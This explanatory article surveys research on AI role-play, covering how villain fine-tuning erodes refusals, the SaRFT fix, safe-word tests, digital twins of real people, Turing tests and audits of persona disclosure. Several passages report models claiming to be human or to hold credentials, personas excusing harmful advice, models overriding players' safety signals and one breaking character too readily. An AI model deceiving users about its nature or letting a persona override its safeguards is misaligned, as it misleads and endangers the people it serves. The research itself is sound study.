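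The copies trained as villains refused the fewest requests. The one trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5%, and the one trained as Gaston refused 44.7%, compared with 88.9% for Stephen Hawking's copy and 94.0% for Queen Catherine's. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals, so some loss would be likely with any character. The wide differences between characters suggest that the content of the dialogue also matters.

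Zhao and colleagues propose SaRFT, a training method that treats riskier lines of dialogue differently from the rest. It compares each line's probability under the original model in three settings: with no special prompt (π_ref), with a prompt describing the character (π_role), and with a prompt that makes the model less safe (π_unsafe).

role score = log(π_role / π_ref)

unsafe score = log(π_unsafe / π_ref)

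The method flags a line if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. It flagged 40% of Freddy Krueger's lines and 20% of Hawking's. Training still uses every line to teach the character, but on flagged lines it adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from the original model's. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged over three test sets and ten characters.

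| Model | Before training | Ordinary role-play training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in all three models, and role-play scores were about the same as with ordinary training. A competing method, which adjusts the model's word choices as it replies, restored almost all of Llama's lost refusals but kept less than half of the improvement in role-play.

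The role-play scores are the weak point because they rely on RoleBench's measure of shared wording. A model could match much of Freddy Krueger's vocabulary without being frightening. The experiments also tested only models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

### Why villains come out badly

A convincing villain lies, threatens and manipulates. To play him fully, a model has to produce text that its developer trained it to avoid, and the portrayal fails if the model softens him.

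Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured how much the portrayals suffer. They chose 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had leading models of the time play them in scenes from their stories. An LLM judge listed every lapse in character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score for a portrayal was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of all lapses, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with four turns and two lapses, rated 2 and 1, would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.9.

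Moral paragons such as Jean Valjean averaged 3.21, and flawed but good characters 3.14. Egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing harm, averaged 2.71, and villains 2.62. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, which is a little surprising if safety training mainly suppresses cruelty.

One scene pairs two schemers from a fantasy novel, the queen Maeve and the king Erawan. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve hurled insults and Erawan shoved and grabbed. This version is arguably nastier on the surface, but it loses what makes the pair dangerous. Reasoning before replying didn't help models play villains. A model's popularity as a general chatbot also poorly predicted how well it played them.

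Yi and colleagues attribute models' weaker portrayals of villains to safety training, which is plausible but only partly supported by their data. Models lost more points on average for lapses in playing characters with negative traits (3.41) than those with positive ones (3.16). But they did at least as badly with characters described as loyal as with those described as manipulative. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest on villains, below the Claude models that the paper singles out as strongly safety-trained. Schemers may also be harder to write than heroes. A direct test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

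In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the share of villains' dialogue in a model's training data from zero to half. The model got steadily better at reproducing characters' knowledge and style, but its scores on tests of offensiveness and bias got worse. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) proposes a way to make immoral characters more faithful and acknowledges that the method's success increases the risk of misuse.

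### Unsafe text and harmed users

None of these experiments measures harm to a person. A toxicity score depends on the wording of a reply, not on who reads it or why. A horror fan who chose to talk to Freddy Krueger may enjoy a threat that would frighten somebody else. A refusal test counts every harmful request that the model answers, whether or not the answer would help a criminal. Researchers or other models wrote the requests, so answering them hurt nobody.

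The tests can also miss harm. A gentle companion chatbot that tells a lonely user nobody else understands them might score close to zero for toxicity. Assessing the deaths and lawsuits involving chatbot characters requires evidence about particular users and their conversations, which no benchmark supplies. Benchmarks can establish that a persona makes a safeguard less reliable, and by roughly how much in a given model.

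### Banning villains or limiting what they say

An operator could refuse to offer villains, but this would deprive novelists and game designers of characters such as Freddy Krueger and would solve only part of the problem. Of the 95 characters in RoleBench, Tang and colleagues class 21 as villains. Even if those 21 had refused nothing in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, and the other 74 had refused as often as the original model, the average refusal rate would have been 77%. The actual rate was slightly lower, so characters who are not villains must also have refused less often. In one example from that paper, the playful tone of Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, served to excuse harmful advice.

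The alternative is to keep the character and limit the content. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with two replies from the Joker. In the first, he gives instructions for making a bomb. In the second, which is safer and arguably better drama, he talks about his motives and his philosophy of chaos.

Their method makes the model more cautious only when a question touches on what makes that villain dangerous. The model first writes two target scores for its reply, one for safety and one for role-play, and then writes a reply to match. They also gave it extra training on villains facing the questions most likely to draw out something harmful. They report better safety with very little loss in role-play. But they assessed safety with multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior more directly than whether it would withhold dangerous instructions while playing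 the Joker.

This approach suits information that is dangerous outside the story, such as bomb instructions, which work no matter which character recites them. It would still let a villain threaten Batman or Maeve manipulate Erawan, since only fictional characters are affected. Manipulation becomes a problem when the villain's partner in the scene is the user, because flattery and guilt can work on a real person even in a fictional setting. Activation capping, which holds a model near the assistant persona, would be less selective and would probably make the villain less convincing while reducing the risk.

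### When the player asks to stop

Some players will need a model that is playing a villain to drop the role completely. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They told three models to play a menacing game character who stays in role but respects the player's safety signals. The scenarios included a safe word. GPT-5-mini played the users in 240 conversations of up to eight turns with each model, and it also judged the replies.

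Qwen3-32B overrode the player's safety signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem, breaking character in 73%. Its lapses were concentrated where players used out-of-game controls or stepped outside the story, so some of them may have been correct responses to a player who wanted a pause.

The software searched for the kinds of user most likely to cause a failure and then tried variations on them, so these rates don't show how often a model would fail in a real game. The contrast between the models is more informative. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a model breaks whichever instruction conflicts with its trained habits, and their results for other roles fit that idea. Qwen3-32B, told to act as a tutor who never gives the full solution, gave it in 84% of conversations. Training to be helpful would explain why a model gives in to the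 student, just as training to be cautious may lead one to drop the villain role too soon.

An operator can use ordinary software, rather than the model, to check each message for an agreed safe word and end the scene when it appears, much as Zhang's filter removed secrets before the model saw them. A player who is in distress but never uses the word, or who expresses distress only through the story, still depends on the model to notice.

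## Comparisons of simulated individuals with the real people

Researchers can check some of a simulated Socrates's answers against Plato's dialogues, but if an agent is the digital twin of a living philosophy teacher, only she can say whether it answers as she would. Researchers who simulate living people can put the same questions to the person and the agent, or ask people who know the person to judge. They measure whether the agent predicts the person's answers, reproduces the person's style, and convinces an audience. An agent that does one of these well may still fail at the others. For example, the teacher's twin might get her opinion of school uniforms wrong and still write an email that parents accept as hers.

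### Predicting answers from a two-hour interview

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, using a script by sociologists that ran from the person's life story to their views on policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To question an agent, the team put the person's whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

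The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did all of this again, because people often change their answers, and an agent can hardly be expected to match a person who does not match herself. The team's main measure allows for this:

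normalized accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with herself two weeks later

If a participant repeats 144 of her 177 answers (81%) when asked again, and her agent matches 122 of the original answers (69%), the agent's normalized accuracy is 122/144, or 0.85. These figures are close to the averages in the study, where the agents scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology.

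A score of 0.85 does not mean that the agent captured 85% of the person, mainly because an agent can match many answers without any information about the person, since most people answer some questions alike. The score can also exceed 1. If someone gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An agent that always gives her usual answer will match hers 90% of the time, for a score of 1.10 (0.90/0.82).

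A 2026 revision of the paper shows how much this matters. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that closely resembled something in the interview and repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of the table divides each average by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
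|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Giving everybody the most common answer already scores 0.75. From there, the model closed half of the gap to people's own consistency when given the interview (0.87), and two-thirds when given both the interview and the survey (0.92). These gains are substantial, but much less striking than the scores alone make them look.

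Some of the gain came from finding answers in the transcript. According to Claude Opus 5.5's labels, the interview contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions studying full-time, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

Choices in the economic games were harder to predict, and the interviews did not improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Interviews may be better at recording people's beliefs about themselves than how they act when money is at stake.

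### The digital twin mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker results with even more structured data. Participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took 145 minutes on average. The team made each person's twin by putting all of that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. Then 1,784 people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

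One measure was how close each twin came to its own person:

accuracy = 1 − average difference / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The other measure was the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each outcome. It shows whether people who score higher than others also have twins that score higher than other twins. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

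| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy, but it improved the correlation.

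Peng and colleagues explain how simulated twins based on a person's full data can rank people better than twins based only on demographics, without being more accurate. In their example, two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based only on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on the full data might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

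The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the same model with no personal data than to those of the people the twins represented. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly where people got them wrong, much as models playing a young Harry Potter show knowledge of events he has not yet lived through. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

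### Why the two results are compatible

Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with the agent's across questions, while Peng and colleagues correlated them across people, one question at a time. Suppose Ana answers three questions with 6, 4 and 1, and Ben answers them with 7, 3 and 2. A model given no information about either of them predicts 7, 4 and 1 for both. Across questions, its correlation is 0.99 with Ana and 0.94 with Ben, because both rate the same things high and low. Across people, its predictions have no value because they are the same for Ana and Ben.

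The personality results in the 2026 revision show the same effect. Agents given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 with their person's five trait scores. Yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the average person every time. The interview raised the correlation to 0.83 and cut the error to 0.57.

The questions also differed. The General Social Survey covers work, religion and political attitudes, which people discuss at length in an interview about their lives. The mega-study asked about situations that were often new to participants. Peng and colleagues report that twins built from the same 500 answers had a relative accuracy of 88% in an earlier test, which used questions held back from the original survey. The same kind of twin can therefore produce a figure as high as the one from the interviews or a correlation of only 0.20,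 depending on what researchers ask and how they score it.

Some of the weakness probably comes from the personal data rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same data together with up to 650 participants' real answers to the question at hand, but its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and habits may contain little information about whether that person will share a particular article.

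Park and colleagues checked for some of these distortions in their 2026 revision. Agents given both interview and survey data matched their own person's survey answers 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal data 64% of the time. For agents given only demographic facts, the rates were 61% and 75%, respectively. So rich data can make an agent more like the individual than like the generic model, at least on this survey. The newer model probably doesn't fully explain this, because the mega-study also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1's best result, a correlation of 0.23.

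Three of the researchers behind the interview study have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior. They collected the data and ran the first analyses before founding it, but made the 2026 revisions afterward. The revised paper still reports results unfavorable to such products, including the failure on economic games.

These findings suggest that the company's copy of the philosophy teacher might do fairly well on subjects she covered in two years of lessons. It would be much less reliable when a student asks about something she never discussed, and the student could not tell the difference from the fluency of its reply.

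### Imitating one councillor among many

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% figure from the interviews is based on questionnaires and tasks, not on live conversation or the judgment of someone who knew the person. Research on style instead starts from a person's own speech or writing.

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, simulated meetings of an appeals court, a school board and a district council. They turned public Zoom recordings into about 1.72 million words of transcripts that identify each speaker, and fine-tuned three open models on these transcripts. They also gave the models a profile of each speaker, which GPT-5 wrote from that speaker's 25 longest speeches.

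Two kinds of classifier, both trained to recognize the real speakers, evaluated the simulated lines. The first judged whether a line could plausibly have come from a given person. Lines from the fine-tuned models passed 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 26% to 38% for models that had only a prompt. The second had to choose the speaker from everyone in the setting, and it picked the intended person only 20% to 33% of the time, so a line that was plausible for a particular board member was seldom distinctive enough to identify her.

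People who compared excerpts often found it hard to tell simulated meetings from real ones. This is evidence that the meetings sounded authentic, but it does not establish that a real councillor would take the same positions or cast the same votes as her agent. A researcher using such a simulation to study how an agenda affects debate may not need that much accuracy, but a resident who comes across the transcript, with the councillor's name beside every line, may assume that it accurately represents her views.

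Private individuals' writing also seems hard to copy from a few samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested models on more than 400 everyday authors, giving the models a few examples of each author's writing and a summary of what to write. It concludes that models still struggle to imitate these authors. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reviews research in which human readers failed to notice imitations. It also reports conflicting results on whether imitations can pass software checks of authorship.

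### Experts, friends and strangers as judges

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions and collected four answers from the model to each. Judges then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

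Experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his answers 51% of the time, and readers of philosophy blogs 48%. Ordinary participants, who only had to say which answer came from a real philosopher, did little better than guessing. They also gave higher ratings to the answers that experts had found least like Dennett. An answer that sounds like a philosopher to the public may therefore not sound like Dennett to people who have read him.

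In *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?*, Ng, Tse and colleagues (2024) used language models to imitate ten ordinary people, based only on each person's answers to a ten-question profile on topics such as education, values, tastes and way of speaking. At least seven acquaintances of each person then saw pairs of answers, one real and one generated, and chose the one they thought was real.

The best of seven agents, a custom version of ChatGPT, fooled the acquaintances 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were guessing. The average for all seven was 43%. The agents did better on personal questions than on general ones about ethics or logic. GPT-4 had written the personal questions to suit each participant's background, so these questions may have favored an agent that knew that background. The researchers also corrected spelling and standardized capital letters before showing the answers,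 which removed some of the writing habits that help friends recognize each other.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared how acquaintances and strangers judged imitations of a real person. A volunteer gave them ten years of private messages, which they used to build five imitations on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Some used fine-tuning, some used retrieval or stored memories, and some used both. Seven acquaintances who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real and imitated replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

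The acquaintances most often ranked the real reply first, while the strangers preferred some of the imitations, including one that used stored memories but no fine-tuning. Acquaintances found the versions without fine-tuning the least convincing. Asked whether they were drawn more to big cities or to smaller ones, the volunteer simply chose big cities. The memory-based imitation also leaned toward big cities but added that it sometimes wanted a quieter life, and its answer ranked last. Such balance is typical of a default assistant, but strangers had no reason to find it out of character for the volunteer.

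Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. The results come from one volunteer and a dozen judges, so the contrast between the two audiences is more credible than the exact ranking of the methods.

Familiarity also mattered in IMPersona, an experiment that built agents from people's text messages and had them chat with those people's acquaintances. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the best predictors of whether a judge would detect the imitation were how often the judge and the imitated person texted each other and whether the judge had used AI before.

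Even friends find it hard to recognize someone in a short conversation about an unfamiliar subject. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an agent from ten years of one researcher's messages and recruited 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues as judges. Each judge chatted with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes about a problem such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and guessed which partner was the researcher. When the partners were the researcher and the agent, the judges chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When the partners were the agent and a human friend pretending to be the researcher, the judges chose the agent in 7 of 10.

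With so few rounds, neither result is reliably different from chance. A true success rate from about 43% to 82% would fit the first result. The rules also helped the impostors by discouraging personal questions. A friend who could ask about last year's birthday present might expose an agent immediately. But the judges knew that one partner was an impostor, whereas a friend who gets an ordinary message has no reason to ask such a question.

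### Convincing answers that the politician never gave

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that an imitation can convince strangers. The study used 520 answers by 112 politicians, journalists and other guests on the BBC debate program *Question Time*. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each question in the role of the guest who had originally answered it. The only information it received about each guest was the first paragraph of their Wikipedia article, although it had probably also learned about many of them in training.

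In one study, 948 people chosen to represent the British public rated answers without being told that a machine had written some of them. Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the machine-written imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations. When participants saw both answers side by side, they still rated the imitation as more authentic, but by only 0.22 standard deviations.

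Participants rated real answers as less authentic when the team attributed them to a randomly chosen speaker. They evidently had some idea of what a speaker might say, and the imitations matched that idea. They did not notice that the imitations used a richer vocabulary, repeated more of the question's words and rarely included phrases such as "I think". In a preliminary test, a detection program separated real from generated answers with 89% accuracy.

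The participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer and about a third to be similar. Imitations closer to what the speaker had said did not seem any more genuine (the correlation between similarity and authenticity was −0.16).

This result has two limitations. The real answers were transcripts of live speech, with its hesitations and digressions, while the imitations were tidy written text, and this difference may explain some of the imitations' advantage. Two different answers also need not conflict, since a minister asked about hospitals might talk about funding one evening and staffing the next. The speakers were not asked whether they agreed with the words attributed to them. The experiment does show that the audience's belief depended very little on what the person had said.

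An inaccurate digital twin can still harm the person it imitates. Strangers can judge whether an answer is fluent, relevant and typical of a politician or a teacher, but they usually don't know what the real person would say. Friends and close colleagues are best able to notice a mistake, but they have the least need for a twin because they can ask the person. If a philosophy teacher's twin tells a parent that homework is pointless, a colleague may find this odd, but a parent who has never met her may take this as her view and complain to the school.

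An inaccurate twin can do the person it simulates more harm than an accurate one. Used without her consent, an accurate twin would at least express her own opinions, whereas an inaccurate one would leave her to answer for views she does not hold and to persuade people that a plausible statement in her name was false. A company that cites its twin's low accuracy scores as evidence that nobody could confuse it with her would be relying on the wrong measure.

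### How much data an imitation needs

The amount of data varied enormously between these experiments, and more data did not always mean a more convincing imitation.

| Study | Data on each person | Model or method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbold and colleagues | One Wikipedia paragraph | GPT-4 Turbo | Ratings by the British public |
| Ng and colleagues | Ten profile answers | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Choices by acquaintances |
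| Park and colleagues | Two-hour interview | GPT-4o, later Claude Opus 5.5 | The person's own answers |
| Peng and colleagues | More than 500 answers | GPT-4.1 and others | The person's own answers |
| Merrill and Srivastava | Speeches from public meetings | Three fine-tuned open models | Classifiers and human readers |
| Guo and colleagues | Ten years of messages | Qwen2.5-7B | Rankings by friends and strangers |
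| Wellyanto and colleagues | Ten years of messages | Prompting and retrieval | Live chats with friends |
| *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* | 15 books and 269 articles | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Choices by experts and the public |

Imitations built on a single paragraph convinced a sample of the British public, while those Guo and colleagues built on ten years of messages did not convince the volunteer's acquaintances. Wellyanto and colleagues also used ten years of messages, but ran too few rounds to establish whether friends could tell the agent from the researcher. The studies used different models and tasks, so the table can't isolate the effect of data. Its pattern is nevertheless consistent with results within single studies, where the judges' knowledge of the person made a large difference. Adding more data also brings diminishing returns. Park and colleagues found that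 removing 80% of the interview lowered the share of survey answers matched only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and Guo and colleagues found that automatic similarity scores stopped improving after about eight years of messages.

Most of these studies used models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, or Qwen2.5-7B, which was small even for its time. The main exception is the 2026 rerun of the interview study. Current models would probably fool more experts on Dennett than GPT-3 did, because they write better and can take in far more of his work at once. There is less reason to expect a similar improvement in predicting individual answers, because newer models did no better in the mega-study and even a statistical model trained on real answers did poorly.

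Even if the teacher kept her emails and recorded lessons from the company, someone could still imitate her. Ng and colleagues used a profile that covered a person's education, interests, values and manner of speaking. A student who had spent a year in the teacher's class could fill in much of it from memory.

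## Studies of whether users know they are talking to a machine

Users of a role-playing agent may not know whether they are talking to a person, whereas the friends who judged imitations of people they knew had to work out which person was writing.

Suppose three students use the Socrates tutor. The first believes that a human teacher is writing the replies under the name Socrates. The second knows that the tutor is software but believes its claim to hold a teaching license. The third believes neither, yet confides in the tutor every night and follows its advice. Labeling the tutor "AI" would correct only the first student's mistake.

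### Turing tests with and without a persona

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge chatted with both partners on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Judges who can't tell the two apart should choose the machine about half the time.

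The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), reports these results from 1,023 games:

| Machine | Persona in the prompt | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

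Both versions of the prompt instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human. The persona version also instructed it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang.

That manner suited what the judges looked for. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style as the reason for their verdict. Judges who chose a partner as the human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. A model that knows a great deal therefore has to hold knowledge back to pass as a teenager, much as it does when playing the young Harry Potter.

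The 73% is probably higher than an ordinary persona would achieve, because Jones and Bergen first tried five prompts on seven models and kept the combinations that worked best. Nobody coached the human participants, who might also have done better if told to be terse and use slang. A score above half means the model fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did.

Judges still could not reliably identify the models when they had more time. In a replication with 205 new participants, every game lasted 15 minutes and the typical conversation had 22 messages instead of 8. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the same persona to GPT-5, which judges took for the human 59% of the time. Llama's rate was again 56%, and ELIZA's fell to 17%.

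In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment in Finland weakens this idea. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions written for human players and had it write its own role prompt. They expected its Finnish to reveal that it was a machine, because everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish and makes up little of the training data.

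In 36 games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, 17 judges correctly identified the machine, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. With so few games, judges could still be moderately better than chance. They did worst in the rounds where they relied on language. One judge, for instance, pointed to a missing comma and a colloquial word form, roughly the Finnish for "gonna". The software also told the model to match the length of the human's answers, which removed a clue that a real user might have.

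People did somewhat better in a simpler and much larger game that Wellyanto and colleagues describe. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model with a persona. They correctly identified their partner as a person or a machine in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games with a machine.

### From five minutes to months

A judge in a Turing test knows that one of two partners is a machine and tries to identify it. A companion app user has no human partner for comparison and little reason to ask questions meant to expose a machine. That should make the user easier to fool, but the user also chose an app that advertises AI characters and so starts with more information than a judge does.

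Over months of use, a character also has many more chances to forget a name, contradict itself or lapse into the default assistant persona. Jones and Bergen think that tests lasting hours might be harder for models to pass. But unlike a judge in a Turing test, a user doesn't have to give a verdict, and one who notices a lapse may already be fond of the character and excuse it. Five-minute conversations with strangers don't measure this effect.

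The tests are therefore a better guide to brief encounters in which users aren't told whether they are talking to a machine, such as a message on a dating site, than to companion apps. Experience with chatbots may not help users much in such encounters. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and either frequent chatbot use or knowledge of language models, although *Identity from the Outside* interprets earlier tests as tentative evidence that practiced judges do better.

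### A neurosurgeon's missing residency

Users who are unsure whether they are talking to a machine can ask. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open models four questions, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge and expertise. An LLM judge checked each of the 19,200 answers for any sign that the speaker was an AI, including a mention of training data. Nearly every answer contained such a sign when the model had no professional persona, compared with 36% when it had one.

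| Persona | First answer discloses AI | Average over four answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The gap between the financial advisor and the neurosurgeon may have little to do with their professions. The advisor's prompt mentioned only that it had helped hundreds of clients, while the neurosurgeon's gave it 25 years of experience at top medical centers. Diep tested only one wording per profession, so the neurosurgeon's more detailed biography may have led the model to produce a more elaborate fiction.

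Differences between models were larger still. Averaged over the four professions, DeepSeek-V3 disclosed that it was an AI in 74% of answers, Llama 3.3 70B in 4% and Llama 3.1 8B in 3%. Model size explains little of this variation. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B disclosed in 73% of answers, while the version that reasons at length, which is the same size, did so in 24%.

The four questions did not include "Are you an AI?", so a low rate doesn't mean that a model denied being one. The audit is more relevant to the second student's mistake of believing a claimed credential. In one conversation, a model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. It also acknowledged the limits of its knowledge, so a user watching for overconfidence would have had no reason to object.

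In a second experiment, Diep changed the neurosurgeon's prompt by a few words. The original prompt produced disclosure in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4%, which fits the role-play account. The company with the Socrates tutor could quickly add the more specific instruction, but it would have to test the result, because the instruction's effect ranged from a gain of 89.5 percentage points in one model to a loss of 8 in another.

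### Asking directly

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models directly whether they were an AI, using 20 wordings of the question. Most of the models admitted it almost every time when their prompt described a helpful assistant, but most did so less than 50% of the time when it described a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. An instruction never to admit it cut the rate below 1.5% in every model. Adding a rule before that instruction to always disclose when asked raised the rate again, but to less than 25%.

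Questions written by researchers may differ from the ones people ask. For *RealityTest* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute showed 784 people in 49 countries the end of a conversation and had them write or speak their next line to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% asked outright. Others asked whether the other party was married, or proposed a video call. People asked outright less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

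The institute then put the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI in 92% of replies, GPT-5.1 in 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 66% and GPT-4o in 13%. Google's models were among the lowest. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%). A user who gets a vague reply might do well to rephrase the question.

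Operator instructions still mattered most in the models that did best. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time with no role, but less than 5% of the time after the single sentence "Never say you are AI." Conversation length had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more in one scenario and less in another.

These results suggest that a false answer usually starts with the operator's prompt. Wynne reports in *Is This a Bot?* that all eight flagship models studied concealed that they were AI when told to, but seven also claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it.

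### Oscar Wilde on Character.AI

In audits like these, researchers send their own prompts directly to a model. By contrast, Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, an article for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, quotes replies from characters on consumer services in November 2026. When asked "Are you human?", a time traveler character on Character.AI answered, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" Another character, playing Oscar Wilde, replied, "I am quite human, I assure you."

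When Gausen and colleagues took a screenshot of Character.AI in January 2026, the chat page carried the notice "This is A.I." in small type. They suggest that the design may be deliberate, to technically satisfy transparency requirements without disturbing users' immersion. If the notice was still there in November, it contradicted what the character told users, but it was harder to read than the character's messages.

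This may be harmless in Wilde's case, since few users will think he survived 1900 and those who read the notice learn that no person is typing his lines. A reply that Phillips got on the companion service Nastia is harder to excuse. The character said it was human, "fully flesh and blood", and asked whether the user had been talking to some sketchy characters lately. Nothing in the reply was fantastic enough to mark it as fiction, and the character treated the user's doubt as a little odd.

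Another Nastia character replied that it was "not quite human" and described the technology behind it. Pi, a general companion chatbot, said plainly that it was an AI. Phillips published single replies, which can't show how often characters on any of these services claim to be human. But they show that ordinary users encounter the behavior found in the audits, and that two characters on one service can give opposite answers.

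### What users believe

Audits don't measure whether users believe a character's false answers. To choose its scenarios, *RealityTest* surveyed 503 people, a sample designed to represent the UK population, about times when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 63% could recall such a time, and nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service.

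The team also searched Reddit for discussions of the same subject. Only 7 of the 356 reports from both sources concerned companions or therapy. This is weak evidence that companion users are rarely mistaken, because the survey asked about uncertainty, and a user who was sure that a companion was human would have had nothing to report. The team selected Reddit threads about uncertain identity, so the threads can't show how common that uncertainty is.

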